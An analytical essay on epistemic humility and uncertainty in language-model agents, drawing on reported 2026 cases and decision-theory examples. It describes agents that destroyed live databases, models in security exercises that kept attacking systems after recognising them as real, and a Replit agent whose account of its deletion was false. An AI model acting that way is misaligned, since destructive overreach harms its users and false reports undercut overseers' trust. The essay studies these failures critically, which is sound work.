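# Epistemic humility and model uncertainty in how language-model agents choose actions

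## Agents that act on an incomplete picture of the world

A language-model agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools that affect things outside the conversation. For example, an agent with a terminal and a password can change a database, while a chatbot can only produce text about it. To choose each step, the agent needs some picture of its situation, including which files exist, what a command does, and what the person who set the task wants. That picture is always incomplete and sometimes wrong. Epistemic humility here means a disposition to treat one's own picture as possibly wrong or incomplete and to let that affect what one does. An agent that writes "I may be mistaken" and then does exactly what it would have done anyway lacks this disposition.

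### The July 2026 database loss

In late July 2026, a coding agent destroyed the database of a developer's personal website. The AI Incident Database, a public register of harms involving AI, reproduces the opening lines of the developer's short, angry Reddit post in *Incident 1676* (2026). The developer wrote that they had decided to try Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and that the database was gone within ten minutes. They complained that weaker models had worked on the same project and never done this.

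*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest account of the order of events. The developer was reworking comparison pages and connected the model Claude Opus 5 directly to the site's live database, which was hosted by Supabase. The agent had permission to read the code, run commands, and repair faults in the content and the schema (the description of the database's tables and columns) on its own. It wrote temporary files, ran several commands in Prisma, a tool for managing schemas, and then ran `prisma migrate diff`.

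The command is for making comparisons, and its name suggests that it is harmless. But for some comparisons Prisma needs a "shadow database", a second, disposable database that it empties and then uses to replay the project's migrations (the saved files of successive schema changes) to see what structure they produce. The agent entered the live database's address in the field for the shadow database, so Prisma emptied the live database and began to rebuild it from an out-of-date migrations folder.

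The reset affected all 22 tables, which held users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. The tables for blog posts and API keys disappeared entirely because the old migrations had never included them. A few minutes later, the agent wrote that it had to stop and check for damage. It then told the developer that the database was destroyed and accepted blame. Most of the content was recovered from backups and other copies.

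According to Antipov's headline, the agent mistook the live database for a test one when it ran the command. The details fit at least as well with the agent knowing that the address was live but not knowing that Prisma wipes whatever database is entered in that field. Its false belief would then have been about the command rather than the database. ("Belief" here is shorthand for whatever inside a system makes it act as if something were so, and implies nothing about consciousness.)

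Which check would have helped depends on what the agent got wrong. If it had mistaken the address, it could have compared the address with the live database's in the project's settings, or listed the tables in the database it was about to use, since a disposable database does not normally contain users and reviews. If it had misunderstood the command, it could have made the same comparison, found that the addresses matched, and seen no danger in it. It would have needed to read Prisma's manual, where *About the shadow database* warns never to use one address for both databases, as that "might delete all the data in your database". Either check takes seconds. An agent that verified everything would finish very little, but it is hard to justify skipping the check here.

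On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, reportedly running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a maker of car-rental software, while working on a task in a test environment. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, reported a similar loss by an engineer who was using Claude Code to update a website. The reports are not limited to one company's models. In a forum post, *Critical Bug Report*, a user of Google's Antigravity with Gemini 3.1 Pro described a wiped Supabase database. These anecdotes cannot be used to compute a rate, because nobody counts the sessions in which no data disappeared.

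One might object that the fault lies with the tools rather than the agents, because people make the same mistake. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, azarapersi reports running the same command with the same misplaced address and losing a live business's data. Madden (2026), writing for Prisma's makers in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, calls such losses failures of the tool. Prisma wipes a shadow database on every run without asking, and the new version that Madden is promoting removes shadow databases. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, made a similar argument after the April deletion. He is quoted in 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026) demanding that destructive operations require a confirmation that no agent can complete by itself.

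This seems right, since an agent cannot put the wrong address into a field that does not exist. But Madden also concedes that no tool can stop a process that holds the credentials from opening a raw connection and running anything. And engineers can only remove the traps they have already found, while an agent with a terminal keeps meeting new ones. So safer tools make the agent's disposition matter less, but it still matters.

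### What the agent could have been uncertain about

An agent's world model is whatever inside the system lets it predict its situation and the effects of its actions, whether engineers built it in explicitly or the system learned it implicitly. In July it presumably included a prediction that `migrate diff` would return a useful list of differences. That prediction wasn't written down anywhere, and nobody can look inside the model to read what it predicts about shadow databases.

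Uncertainty about such predictions can be epistemic or aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so more information could reduce it. If the agent sees a 10% chance that the address is the live one, it can settle the question by checking the settings. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the situation itself. The agent might also see a 10% chance that the network connection will drop halfway through the command. If nothing it could find out beforehand would settle the matter, investigating is a waste of time, and it makes more sense to take a backup or use a procedure that survives an interruption. An agent that tracked only the 10% figure could not tell whether to investigate or to prepare for a failure.

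Both cases assume that the truth is among the possibilities the agent considered, but it may not have been. If the agent considered only that the command might print the differences or fail with an error, it gave no weight to the command emptying the database, however cautiously it divided its probabilities between those two outcomes. This is misspecification, where the true situation is not among the possibilities the agent considers. It is a problem for any method that tells the agent to act on its doubts, because the agent's probabilities do not include the doubt that mattered.

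When an agent states probabilities, they can be judged separately on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the probabilities match how often the predictions turn out true. If an agent is well calibrated, about 95% of the commands it rates 95% likely to be harmless will be harmless. Discrimination is how well the agent's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how confident it is on average.

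An agent that runs 100 database commands, five of which destroy data, and assigns each a 95% chance of being safe is perfectly calibrated. Its estimates are still useless for deciding when to stop, because the destructive commands get the same 95% as the rest. Suppose another agent assigns 60% to each of the 95 harmless commands and 30% to each of the five destructive ones. It is poorly calibrated, since all the commands it rated at 60% were safe and none of those it rated at 30% were. But its discrimination is perfect, so a developer who blocked every command rated under 50% would lose no data and no useful work. Calibration still matters when someone has to weigh a probability against the size of a loss. A single deletion like the one in July isn't enough to assess either property, because both describe many judgments.

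All of this matters in practice only if it can lead to cautious action, which means inspecting, asking, deferring, abstaining, or taking a smaller or reversible step instead of the direct one. The July agent had most of these options. It could have listed the tables, asked the developer which database the address belonged to, left the schema repair for a person to approve, or created an empty database and used that as the shadow. The last option would have taken little effort and been safe even for an agent with no doubts about the address.

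### Three failures that look alike from outside

An onlooker in July would have seen the agent run a command and then seen that the database was empty. At least three different faults in the agent could have caused this.

The agent may not have known that the address was live. If someone had saved it as "test", the agent would have had no particular reason to doubt the label, and a careful engineer might have made the same mistake. Checking before every irreversible step would still help, but the main remedy is better information.

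The agent may not have noticed that its knowledge was incomplete. The developer had connected it to the live site, and the migrations folder did not match the tables. If the agent did not treat such signs as grounds for doubt, it would have proceeded just as it does when it knows what it is doing. Teaching it one more fact about Prisma would fix only this case, because the fault lies in how the agent monitors its own knowledge.

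The agent may instead have registered the danger in some internal state and issued the command anyway. In that case, better confidence estimates would not change the outcome, because the agent failed to use its estimate when choosing what to do.

The public record does not settle which of these happened in July. It is more detailed for some incidents of a different sort. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how three of the company's models gained unauthorized access to the systems of real organisations during security exercises. The instructions said that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but this was false because of a misconfiguration. For much of each run, the models did not know this and had good reason not to. Such exercises often include realistic details, so a realistic target was weak evidence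 that anything was wrong.

After that the models diverged. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system it was attacking was real, but it never stopped for that reason. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned early on that its plan would be a real and unacceptable attack if this were the real internet. It then persuaded itself that the setting was simulated, because it did not recognise some security certificates and the system clock showed 2026, and it never reconsidered. This case does not fit neatly under any of the three faults, because the model did notice the doubt but dismissed it through bad reasoning, and then behaved as if it had never noticed. An internal research model also believed for most of its run that its targets were simulated. When it found that one of them was in a cloud account unrelated to the exercise, it concluded that the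 target was real and stopped.

Anthropic warns that this was not a controlled comparison, and adds that even the model that stopped went further than it should have. The tasks differed as well as the models, so the ranking may mean little. The incidents are useful because the models wrote down much of their reasoning during the runs, before the outcome was known, though written reasoning can leave out whatever actually drove a choice.

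### Facts and wishes

In two of the four Opus 4.7 runs, the model reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. By then it had the facts right, but it was wrong about what the people running the exercise wanted and would permit. Their instructions had set no limits on where it could search.

Inspection does less to resolve uncertainty about what the user wants than uncertainty about facts. In the July case of the missing blog table, a query would have shown the agent that the live database contained a table for blog posts that the migrations folder did not mention, but no query could have shown whether the developer wanted to keep the table or had meant to drop it months earlier. To learn that, the agent has to ask or find an instruction that covers the case.

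An agent can also misjudge what its user wants and how a system works at the same time. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) quotes from Crane a statement in which the PocketOS agent conceded "you never asked me to delete anything" and wrote that it should have asked first. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (2026) reports that the agent also admitted to not understanding how the hosting company's storage volumes behave across test and live environments. These are separate problems, one about Crane's wishes and one about a fact, so an agent could fix either without fixing the other.

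### Why an apology is weak evidence

That statement may not accurately describe what went on inside the agent before the deletion. According to TechSpot's summary, the agent confessed that it guessed instead of verifying, which makes it sound as if the agent knew it was guessing and acted anyway.

But a language model composes its explanation from the conversation so far. By the time Crane asked for one, that conversation presumably included the command, the damage and an unhappy user. A different model that had deleted nothing could probably write much the same apology if given the same transcript and question. The apology is evidence that the agent had doubts beforehand only to the extent that an agent with doubts is more likely to write it than an agent without any. Both would very likely write it, so it should hardly change anyone's opinion.

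Such accounts can also be false. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, covered an earlier case in which an agent made by Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze and then apologised. The user later said that the agent's account of the deletion was wrong. The July agent's message that it had to stop and check is a little more informative, since it shows that the agent could check. But the agent sent it minutes after running the command, so it is not evidence that the agent had any doubt at the time.

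Building epistemic humility into an agent, or judging whether a system has it, therefore raises three questions. Can the agent represent uncertainty about its situation, including what its user wants? Does that uncertainty change what the agent does when it should? And how could an outsider check either of these, seeing only the agent's commands, their outcomes and any text it produces?

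## What an agent needs in order to act with humility

An agent needs six things for its doubts to improve its actions: a world model to be uncertain about, alternatives within that model that it hasn't ruled out, some representation that the whole model may be wrong, a way for that representation to affect its choices, sensitivity to stakes and reversibility, and doubts that last through a long task. The lack of any one of these could explain why the July agent destroyed the database.

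### A world model to be uncertain about

A script that runs `prisma migrate diff` every night doesn't predict what the command will do, so it has no prediction that could be uncertain. Its author can make it pause for confirmation, but it will then pause every night, whether or not anything is wrong.

Richens, Abel and colleagues proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that an agent must have an internal model of the world if it is good at a wide enough range of multi-step tasks. For such agents, this rules out what the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991, that intelligent behaviour can emerge from reacting to the world directly, without an internal representation of it.

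The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The chance that an action leads from one state to another never changes, every state can be reached from every other, and the agent always sees which state it is in. The agent uses a fixed rule to choose each action based on its goal and the history so far. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of subgoals. The only assumption about the agent's ability is that, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent.

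Under these assumptions, the agent's choices contain an estimate of every transition probability in the environment, which is what Richens and colleagues mean by a world model. The proof is a procedure for reading the estimate off. Suppose an outsider wants to know how likely an action is to have a certain result. The outsider gives the agent a goal that it can reach in either of two ways: try the action ten times and get the result at most r times, or try it ten times and get the result more than r times. The agent's first move commits it to one or the other. With r at 0, a capable agent will usually bet on "more than r". As the outsider raises r, the agent at some point switches to "at most r". If it switches at 7, the probability is about 0.7. Deeper goals allow more tries and a finer estimate, and for a true probability P the error is at most

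√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If n is 101 and the agent does at least 90% as well as the best possible one, the estimate of a probability of 0.1 is off by at most about 0.045.

Richens and colleagues also ran a version of the procedure on agents they had trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed some goals completely, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the average error was still low and shrank at about the predicted rate as goal depth increased. The result depends on long tasks, because an agent that is perfect at getting immediate results but no good at anything longer need not have a world model.

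A coding agent never sees the full state of a server, so the assumption of full observation matters. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes that assumption and also allows agents that act partly at random. Cifuentes points out that the goals in the extended theorem refer to the real state of the world, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. If goals refer only to what the agent observes, even an optimal agent need not know the world behind the observations. For example, "no live data disappears" is a goal about the world, while "the command finishes without an error message" is a goal about observations. An agent rewarded only for output without errors could earn full reward without learning what happens to the data.

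None of this shows that a capable agent treats its world model as fallible. Suppose two agents both put the chance of some result at 0.7, one after ten tries and the other after ten million. They would switch bets at about the same point, so the outsider would recover the same model from both, even though the agent with ten tries has much more reason to look again before relying on the number. The procedure recovers an agent's estimate of the chance but not how far the agent trusts it. The error bound doesn't measure that trust either, because it describes the outsider's reconstruction. Richens and colleagues say that they prove only that the model exists in the agent's policy, and they make no claim about whether the agent plans with it or what the agent knows.

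The theorem is also weakest for rare disasters and irreversible actions, where humility matters most. With the same n and δ as above, the error on a one-in-a-thousand outcome can be nearly five times its probability, so a competent agent could treat a rare disaster as impossible. The theorem assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other, which means it can undo any action. Erasing a database that has no backup can't be undone, so the theorem doesn't cover actions of this kind.

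### Alternatives within the model

An agent can make predictions while considering only one account of its situation. If the July agent took for granted that the address belonged to a test database, listing the tables would have seemed pointless, because it expected no result that could change its plan. It would have had a reason to check only if it gave some weight to the possibility that the database was live.

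A terminal prompt may look the same whether an agent is connected to a live server or a copy, though a deletion would have very different results. Theory gives some reason to expect capable agents to track such differences. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) studies agents with low average regret, meaning that they miss only a small share of the success they could have had. Nayebi proves that an agent with low regret on tasks that depend on such a difference must represent it in some belief-like memory.

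Nayebi's proof treats each prediction as a bet between two options. Good performance forces an agent to distinguish sharply between them when one is much more likely to succeed, but much less so when the odds are close and the agent ought to be unsure. For example, an agent with a regret of 5% can pick the worse option in at most about 6% of cases if the options succeed 90% and 10% of the time, but in more than a quarter of cases if they succeed 55% and 45% of the time.

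Whether an agent tracks a difference also depends on its tasks. Nayebi notes that no theorem of this sort can show that an agent must track a difference its goals never test. For example, an agent trained only on disposable databases had no incentive in training to remember which databases are live.

### Doubt about the model as a whole

An agent that keeps several possibilities open can still have a misspecified model, because the truth may not be among them. Formal rules exist for acting in that case, but to know when to apply them, the agent needs a way to recognize that its list of possibilities may be incomplete.

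To help agents act with humility, Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025), in *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, borrow the Buddhist idea of "emptiness", by which they mean treating beliefs, goals and values as approximate, provisional representations. They express the idea in active inference, a framework from neuroscience in which a system perceives and acts to reduce its prediction errors. Such a system combines its prior probability for each possible situation with how well that situation explains what it observes. They raise the prior to a power α, so that a lower α makes prior beliefs count for less.

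For example, suppose the agent assigns a 5% probability to the address being live, then lists the tables and finds one full of users, which is four times as likely in a live database as in a test one. The probability rises to 17% with α at 1, which is ordinary Bayesian updating, and to 48% with α at 0.5.

This makes an agent easier to correct, but it does not help the agent notice a possibility it has left out. If the agent gives zero probability to "Prisma wipes whatever database is in this field", that probability stays at zero, because zero raised to any positive power is zero. Lowering α also weakens correct beliefs, not just mistaken ones. An agent that is 95% sure, and right, that a command deletes data should not change its mind because of one misleading log line.

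Laukkonen and colleagues offer a partial answer, which they call epistemic depth, a global model that monitors every other layer of the system, tracks how far to trust each one, and adjusts them accordingly. Such a system could become less confident in its beliefs about Prisma while staying confident in its beliefs about arithmetic. This seems about right as a description of what an agent needs, but they have not built one, and the idea comes from a theory of consciousness. They hold that functional analogues of contemplative insight may be enough even if the system experiences nothing, so a builder can treat epistemic depth as an engineering target.

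### A link from doubt to choice

An agent can have all of this and still act as though it had no doubts. Some accounts of humility would not count that as a failure. *The Polite Liar* (2025), for example, argues that a model can be well calibrated and still arrogant if its wording conveys more confidence than it should, and it treats humility as a matter of how the model presents what it knows. That standard is sensible for a chatbot that gives legal information, but an agent could meet it by writing a carefully hedged note about a command and then running the command anyway.

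*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) gives a more useful definition for agents. The belief-action gap is the expected value an agent loses by taking the action it chose instead of the best action under its own estimated belief. Suppose the July agent thought there was a 10% chance that the address was live, and that running the command is worth 10 points if the address is a test database's and −1,000 if it is live. Creating an empty shadow database first is worth 8 points either way. Running the command then has an expected value of −91, so an agent that runs it has a gap of 8 − (−91) = 99 points.

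The definition excludes losses caused by ignorance. Even an agent that makes the best choice here, creating the empty database, wastes 2 points of effort in the 90% of cases where the address was harmless, an average of 1.8 points. The agent would need more information to avoid that 1.8-point loss, whereas choosing better would be enough to avoid the loss of 99.

However, a small gap does not prove that an agent is humble. An agent that is certain the address belongs to a test database has a gap of zero when it runs the command.

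### Sensitivity to stakes and reversibility

Whether an agent should check before acting depends on how bad the outcome could be as well as how likely it is, so the agent cannot use a fixed threshold, such as checking whenever doubt exceeds 5%. If the bad outcome in the example lost 5 points instead of 1,000, running the command would be worth 8.5 points and would be the right choice, with the same 10% doubt. An agent that ignores the size of the loss will either bother its user about minor matters or take small chances of disaster.

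In the blog post *Humble Superintelligence*, Schwitzgebel (2026) proposes making superintelligent AI humble, cautious and multilateral so that it is less likely to wipe out humanity. A humble AI recognises a significant chance that those who disagree with it are right. A cautious AI tests an intervention first, takes a small step, then pauses to see what happens. A multilateral AI seeks the support of others before it acts, without manipulating them. Schwitzgebel writes that caution is "often a corollary of humility", though designers could probably also instil it directly.

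The inference works in the July case only because wiping a live database is so much worse than a short delay. If an agent is unsure which of two labels suits a button, and can change the label back in a second, humility gives it no reason to wait. Sometimes waiting is the irreversible option, for example when a backup is about to expire. Some actions also can't be tried on a small scale first.

Humility can even make an agent less cautious. Suppose the agent suspects that the address is live and the developer insists that it is not. If the agent takes seriously the chance that the developer is right, it may well defer and run the command. It should hold back because of how much would be lost if the developer is mistaken, and it cannot work that out by considering who is more likely to be right.

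Schwitzgebel does offer reasons besides self-doubt to lean towards caution. One comes from Edmund Burke, the critic of the French Revolution, who held that existing institutions have proved themselves over time, while sudden change has wide effects that nobody can foresee. His argument seems to apply to a database that has served a website for years, and less so to a script written yesterday.

An agent also needs to know how many other agents could take the same action. If any one of them can take it alone, it can happen even when 99% of them think it a mistake. For example, if each of 100 agents has an independent 1% chance of wrongly concluding that a deletion is for the best, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will reach that conclusion. An agent cannot discover this risk by examining its own confidence, even if that confidence is well calibrated.

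Schwitzgebel accepts that a cautious agent will often not do what it thinks is best. If the agent has already accounted for its doubts in judging what is best, it needs a further reason to hold back. One such reason is the number of other agents who could act, and another is the chance that the whole calculation rests on a wrong model. Schwitzgebel's claim is therefore fair, but a builder should not count on humility to produce caution and should give the agent a way to represent stakes and reversibility directly.

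### Doubts that last

An agent also has to keep a doubt in mind until something resolves it. In Anthropic's security exercises, Claude Mythos 5 argued itself out of a correct doubt.

Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate but Not Humble*, studied how four agent systems, including Claude Code, handle doubts over whole runs. Some tasks were factual questions with contradictory evidence. Others were long research tasks in which a conflict could arise along the way because the underlying model started with a confident but wrong belief. They define humility by three behaviours: the agent identifies the conflict, tries to resolve it with its tools, and escalates any remaining uncertainty to the user in its final answer.

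Mentions of the conflicting answers peaked in the first tenth of a run, and several systems did little to follow up afterwards or acknowledge the conflict at the end. Some of the more accurate systems noticed conflicts while working but then gave wrong final answers without admitting doubt. The early peak may not mean much, since in the simpler tasks the conflict is presented with the question. The failure to acknowledge it at the end is harder to explain that way. However, a language model did the scoring, and human annotators agreed with each other on only 76% of the judgments about whether an agent had noticed a conflict. The tasks also end in an answer, so an agent that ignores a conflict does nothing irreversible.

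An agent can also lose a doubt through rewording. An agent that works for hours may have to condense its notes, and a single summary can shorten "probably the test address, not checked" to "test address", although the agent has learned nothing new. Or an agent may hesitate when told to delete the tables but not when told to reset the schema, even though both would destroy the same data. Evidence, unlike rewording, should be able to end a doubt. If the agent checks the address and finds that it belongs to an empty database, it should stop worrying about the address.

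### A pilot test of contemplative prompts

Laukkonen and colleagues tested their proposal on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They took 100 prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark of requests that tend to draw harmful replies, and gave each to the model in seven versions: once unchanged and once with each of six contemplative instructions. Four of the instructions covered emptiness, mindfulness (monitoring one's own reasoning), non-duality (not drawing a sharp line between self and others), and boundless care (giving priority to relieving suffering), and a fifth combined them. The sixth, "prior relaxation", had the model write down which of its beliefs might be wrong before answering. GPT-4o also graded the replies from 0 to 100.

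| Instruction | Mean score | Gain over standard | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (none) | 59.42 | – | – |
| Combined | 74.71 | 15.29 | 0.96 |
| Boundless care | 71.63 | 12.21 | 0.77 |
| Non-duality | 71.26 | 11.84 | 0.72 |
| Mindfulness | 69.38 | 9.96 | 0.62 |
| Prior relaxation | 68.86 | 9.44 | 0.58 |
| Emptiness | 64.65 | 5.23 | 0.33 |

Cohen's d is the gain divided by the typical spread of the scores, and 0.8 conventionally counts as large. Laukkonen and colleagues state it only for the combined instruction, and the other values are calculated from their means and standard deviations. Every gain was statistically significant except the one for emptiness (p = 0.19). This result does not rule out an effect, especially since the analysis treated the seven sets of replies as unrelated even though they answered the same 100 prompts.

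The larger problem is that the test has little to do with how a model acts when it is uncertain. One of the prompts asks for psychological tricks to stop a girlfriend from leaving. The model doesn't need more information to decline, and it has no tools for getting any. A model that treated every request as suspect would do well, so the test cannot show whether a model is doubtful in the right cases.

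The grading also makes the results hard to interpret because it rewarded much the same qualities that the contemplative instructions called for. Acknowledging uncertainty made up 10% of the score, and wisdom, empathy and constructive guidance made up 40%. The emptiness instruction explicitly included acknowledging uncertainty where appropriate, so its gain of about 5 points could in principle come entirely from added phrases expressing uncertainty. Prior relaxation is closest to what an agent needs, but its instruction also included considering what harm the reply might do, and that alone could explain the improvement.

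### Humility does not supply good aims

An agent could meet all six requirements and still pursue terrible ends. If its task is to steal money, humility makes it more likely to succeed, because it double-checks account numbers and tries a small transfer first.

Laukkonen and colleagues concede that emptiness and non-duality may not be enough to produce benevolent motives, so they add boundless care. In their emptiness instruction, they ask the model to treat its directives as "contextually sensitive guidelines rather than fixed imperatives". That might loosen a model's attachment to a bad goal, but it might equally loosen its attachment to a rule against touching live databases.

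Schwitzgebel's post also draws on Daoism and imagines a superintelligence that lets humans be, much as a nature lover lets wild animals be. A commenter, Jared Harris, raised a similar worry that this attitude could turn into preserving natural beauty against the wishes of the people concerned. Schwitzgebel was inclined to agree.

So humility alone cannot make an agent safe. But an agent can also cause harm without bad aims. The July agent was apparently trying to do the job its developer had given it, but it lacked a check on its understanding of the situation. Uncertainty about what the user wants does have some bearing on aims, since an agent that may have misread its instructions has a reason to ask, but only if it already aims to do what the user wants.

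## When uncertainty should change what an agent does

An agent needs a way to tell which doubts are worth stopping for. The standard method in decision theory is to choose the action with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

### The expected-value rule

In an invented example, a developer has told an agent to clear out old test databases, and the agent is 95% sure that the one it is looking at is a test copy. Deleting a test copy gains 1 point, deleting a live database loses 1,000, and leaving the database alone gains nothing. The agent can also run a check that always gives the right answer but loses 0.1 points for the time and effort it takes.

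Deleting the database straight away has an expected value of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −49.05. If the agent checks first and deletes the database only if it is a test copy, the expected value is 0.95 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.85. So the agent should check, even though 19 checks out of 20 will confirm that the database is a test copy.

How sure would it have to be to skip the check? Both plans gain the point when the database is a test copy. The only difference is that deleting unchecked risks the loss, while checking costs 0.1 every time. So the agent should delete unchecked only if

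chance of being wrong × loss < cost of the check

With a loss of 1,000, the agent should act without checking only if it is more than 99.99% sure that the database is a test copy. If it is less than 10% sure, it should leave the database alone without checking, because the expected gain is less than the 0.1 lost by checking.

Now suppose there is a reliable backup, so that deleting the live database loses only 1 point. Deleting without checking is then worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, more than the 0.85 for checking first, so the agent should skip the check even though it is as unsure as before.

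| | No backup (loss of 1,000) | Backup (loss of 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Delete unchecked | −49.05 | 0.90 |
| Check first | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Leave it alone | 0 | 0 |
| Confidence needed to skip the check | 99.99% | 90% |

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example. An agent has a shipping address it stored sixty days ago with a recorded confidence of 0.72. It can reasonably send printed documents there without asking, but it should confirm the address before sending something valuable. A score computed from the memory alone can't distinguish the two shipments, because the memory is the same in both.

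At 95% confidence, checking is better than deleting unchecked for any loss above 2 points, so the agent doesn't need to know whether a live database is worth 200 points or 20,000. It does need to know whether the backup works, because backups can be lost too, as PocketOS's were along with its live database. If restoring succeeds only 90% of the time, the average loss is about 101 points and deleting unchecked is worth about −4. Skipping the check is right only if the backup works at least 99.9% of the time, and few people have tested theirs that well.

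*Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) distinguishes actions that can be undone if all goes well from actions that can be undone within a fixed budget even in the worst case. It suggests that an agent escalate to a human before taking an action that lacks an acceptable worst-case guarantee.

### The value of information

The most that any check can be worth is the value of perfect information. The decision analyst Ronald Howard set out the theory in *Information Value Theory* (1966), using the example of a construction company that would like to know its rivals' lowest bid before it makes its own. If P(s) is the probability of situation s and U(a, s) is the value of taking action a in that situation, then

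value of perfect information = Σₛ P(s) × maxₐ U(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ P(s) × U(a, s)

The first term is the value the agent can expect if it learns the situation and then picks the best action, and the second is the value it can expect if it has to pick now.

Without a backup, an agent that knew the truth would gain 1 point 95% of the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 0.95. If the agent must choose without checking, its best option is to leave the database alone, which is worth 0. Perfect information is therefore worth 0.95 − 0 = 0.95, far more than the 0.1 points lost by checking. With a backup, the best immediate choice is to delete, which is worth 0.90. Perfect information is then worth 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 points lost, so checking is not worthwhile.

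The first figure does not include the average loss of 50 points from deleting without checking, because an agent that cannot check can avoid that loss by deleting nothing. The check is valuable because it gives the agent a chance to finish the job safely.

Information that cannot change the agent's choice is therefore worth nothing, however much uncertainty it removes. Wang and colleagues show that a common way of scoring checks is flawed because it measures how much a check reduces the expected loss of an action the agent will take regardless. That score can never be positive, since good and bad news average out to what the agent already believed, so an agent that used it would never check anything.

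### What overconfidence costs

Suppose the agent reports 99.995% confidence in cases like this one but is right only 95% of the time. It estimates that deleting unchecked is worth 0.94995 and checking first is worth 0.89995, so it deletes. The true values are −49.05 and 0.85, so it does 49.9 points worse on average than if it had checked. Its belief-action gap is zero because it chose the action it estimated to be better, so the whole loss comes from the bad estimate.

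The opposite error loses about a thousandth as many points. An agent that reports 95% confidence when it is right 99.995% of the time runs a check it could have skipped and loses 0.05 points. With the backup in place, the overconfident agent loses nothing, because deleting without checking is also the right choice at 95%.

An agent's claim to be 99.99% confident is very hard to verify. Showing with the usual 95% statistical confidence that the agent errs less than once in 10,000 cases where it claims this would take about 30,000 such cases in a row without an error. Until somebody has that record, it seems sensible for an agent to make quick checks before destructive actions, however high its stated confidence. Wang and colleagues estimate how likely stored information is to be wrong from several inputs, including its age, its source and the model's stated confidence, which they don't treat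 as a probability in itself.

### Checks that can be wrong

Real checks are rarely decisive. Suppose the check in the example gives the right answer 99% of the time, for live and test databases alike. Without a backup, checking first is then worth 0.95 × 0.99 − 0.05 × 0.01 × 1,000 − 0.1 = 0.34, which is still better than leaving the database alone. But if the check is right only 98% of the time, a database it identifies as a test database still has about a 0.1% chance of being live, which is just enough to make deleting it worse than leaving it alone. The check is then useless, because the agent would leave the database alone whatever the result.

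Wang and colleagues prove that, in general, if running an imperfect check lowers the payoff by a small enough amount, then as the stakes rise with the belief held fixed, the best choice moves from acting, to checking, to declining without a check. With the 99% check, the agent should delete without checking if the loss is below about 2.2 points, check if it is between that and about 1,680, and leave the database alone if it is higher. If the check is perfect and running it lowers the payoff only a little, declining without a check does not become the best choice, however high the stakes rise.

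Two weak checks may be worth making together even when one alone is not. If an agent has two 98% checks whose errors are independent, and makes the second only when the first is favourable, the plan is worth about 0.70. An agent that values each check separately will miss this, because the first has no value alone. The plan's value depends heavily on the errors being independent, and they may not be. For example, two configuration files copied from the same mistaken source provide only as much evidence as one.

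Wang and colleagues built AMV-Guard, which sits between an agent's plan and its execution and considers up to two checks ahead. In ToolSandbox, a simulated environment for tool-using agents, it spent 34% less on checks than a fixed policy with the same information, and neither approved a harmful action. A policy that ran every available check spent more than either and still had a harm rate of about 24%. The tests included stored facts that no check could verify and checks that gave unreliable answers, so the agent sometimes had to decline to act. This probably explains why running every check did not prevent all harm.

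### Uncertainty about a probability

The 5% chance that the database is live might be a well-supported estimate or a rough one. One agent might know from long records that 5% of the company's "test" labels are wrong. A newcomer might think there is a 75% chance that all the labels are right and a 25% chance that a fifth of them are wrong, which also averages to 5%.

If both agents must choose now, once, and with no chance to learn more, they should make the same choice. Deleting without a backup has an expected value of −49.05 for the first agent and 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (0.8 − 200) = −49.05 for the newcomer. *Uncertainty about Probability* (Howard, 1988) states the general rule that a decision made without further information must use the average of the possible probabilities. *When Is Uncertainty About Uncertainty Worth Characterizing?* concludes that the extra work of reporting how unsure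 they are of their probabilities, which risk analysts are often advised to do, accomplishes nothing if the final decision has to rest on what people know now.

An agent's uncertainty about the labels matters when it can learn more before acting. Suppose a colleague can say whether the company's labels are reliable but knows nothing about this database. The first agent knows how reliable they are and gains nothing by asking. The newcomer has a 75% chance of hearing that the labels are reliable, which would make it safe to delete, so without a backup the answer is worth 0.75 points. An answer about the database itself would be worth 0.95 points to either agent. Howard shows that knowing whether an event will happen is always worth at least as much as knowing its probability.

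The difference also matters when errors repeat. Suppose 100 copies of the agent each delete one database. Every database has a backup, so each copy is right to skip the check if it considers only its own case. Under either agent's beliefs, five of the deletions will be mistakes on average. But suppose the company's staff can restore only seven databases before customers start leaving. If each label has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of eight or more mistakes is about 13%. Under the newcomer's beliefs it is about 25%, because about 20 deletions will be mistakes if the labels are unreliable.

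More uncertainty is not always worse, though. If one mistake were enough to ruin the company, its chance of survival would be 75% under the newcomer's beliefs and less than 1% under the first agent's.

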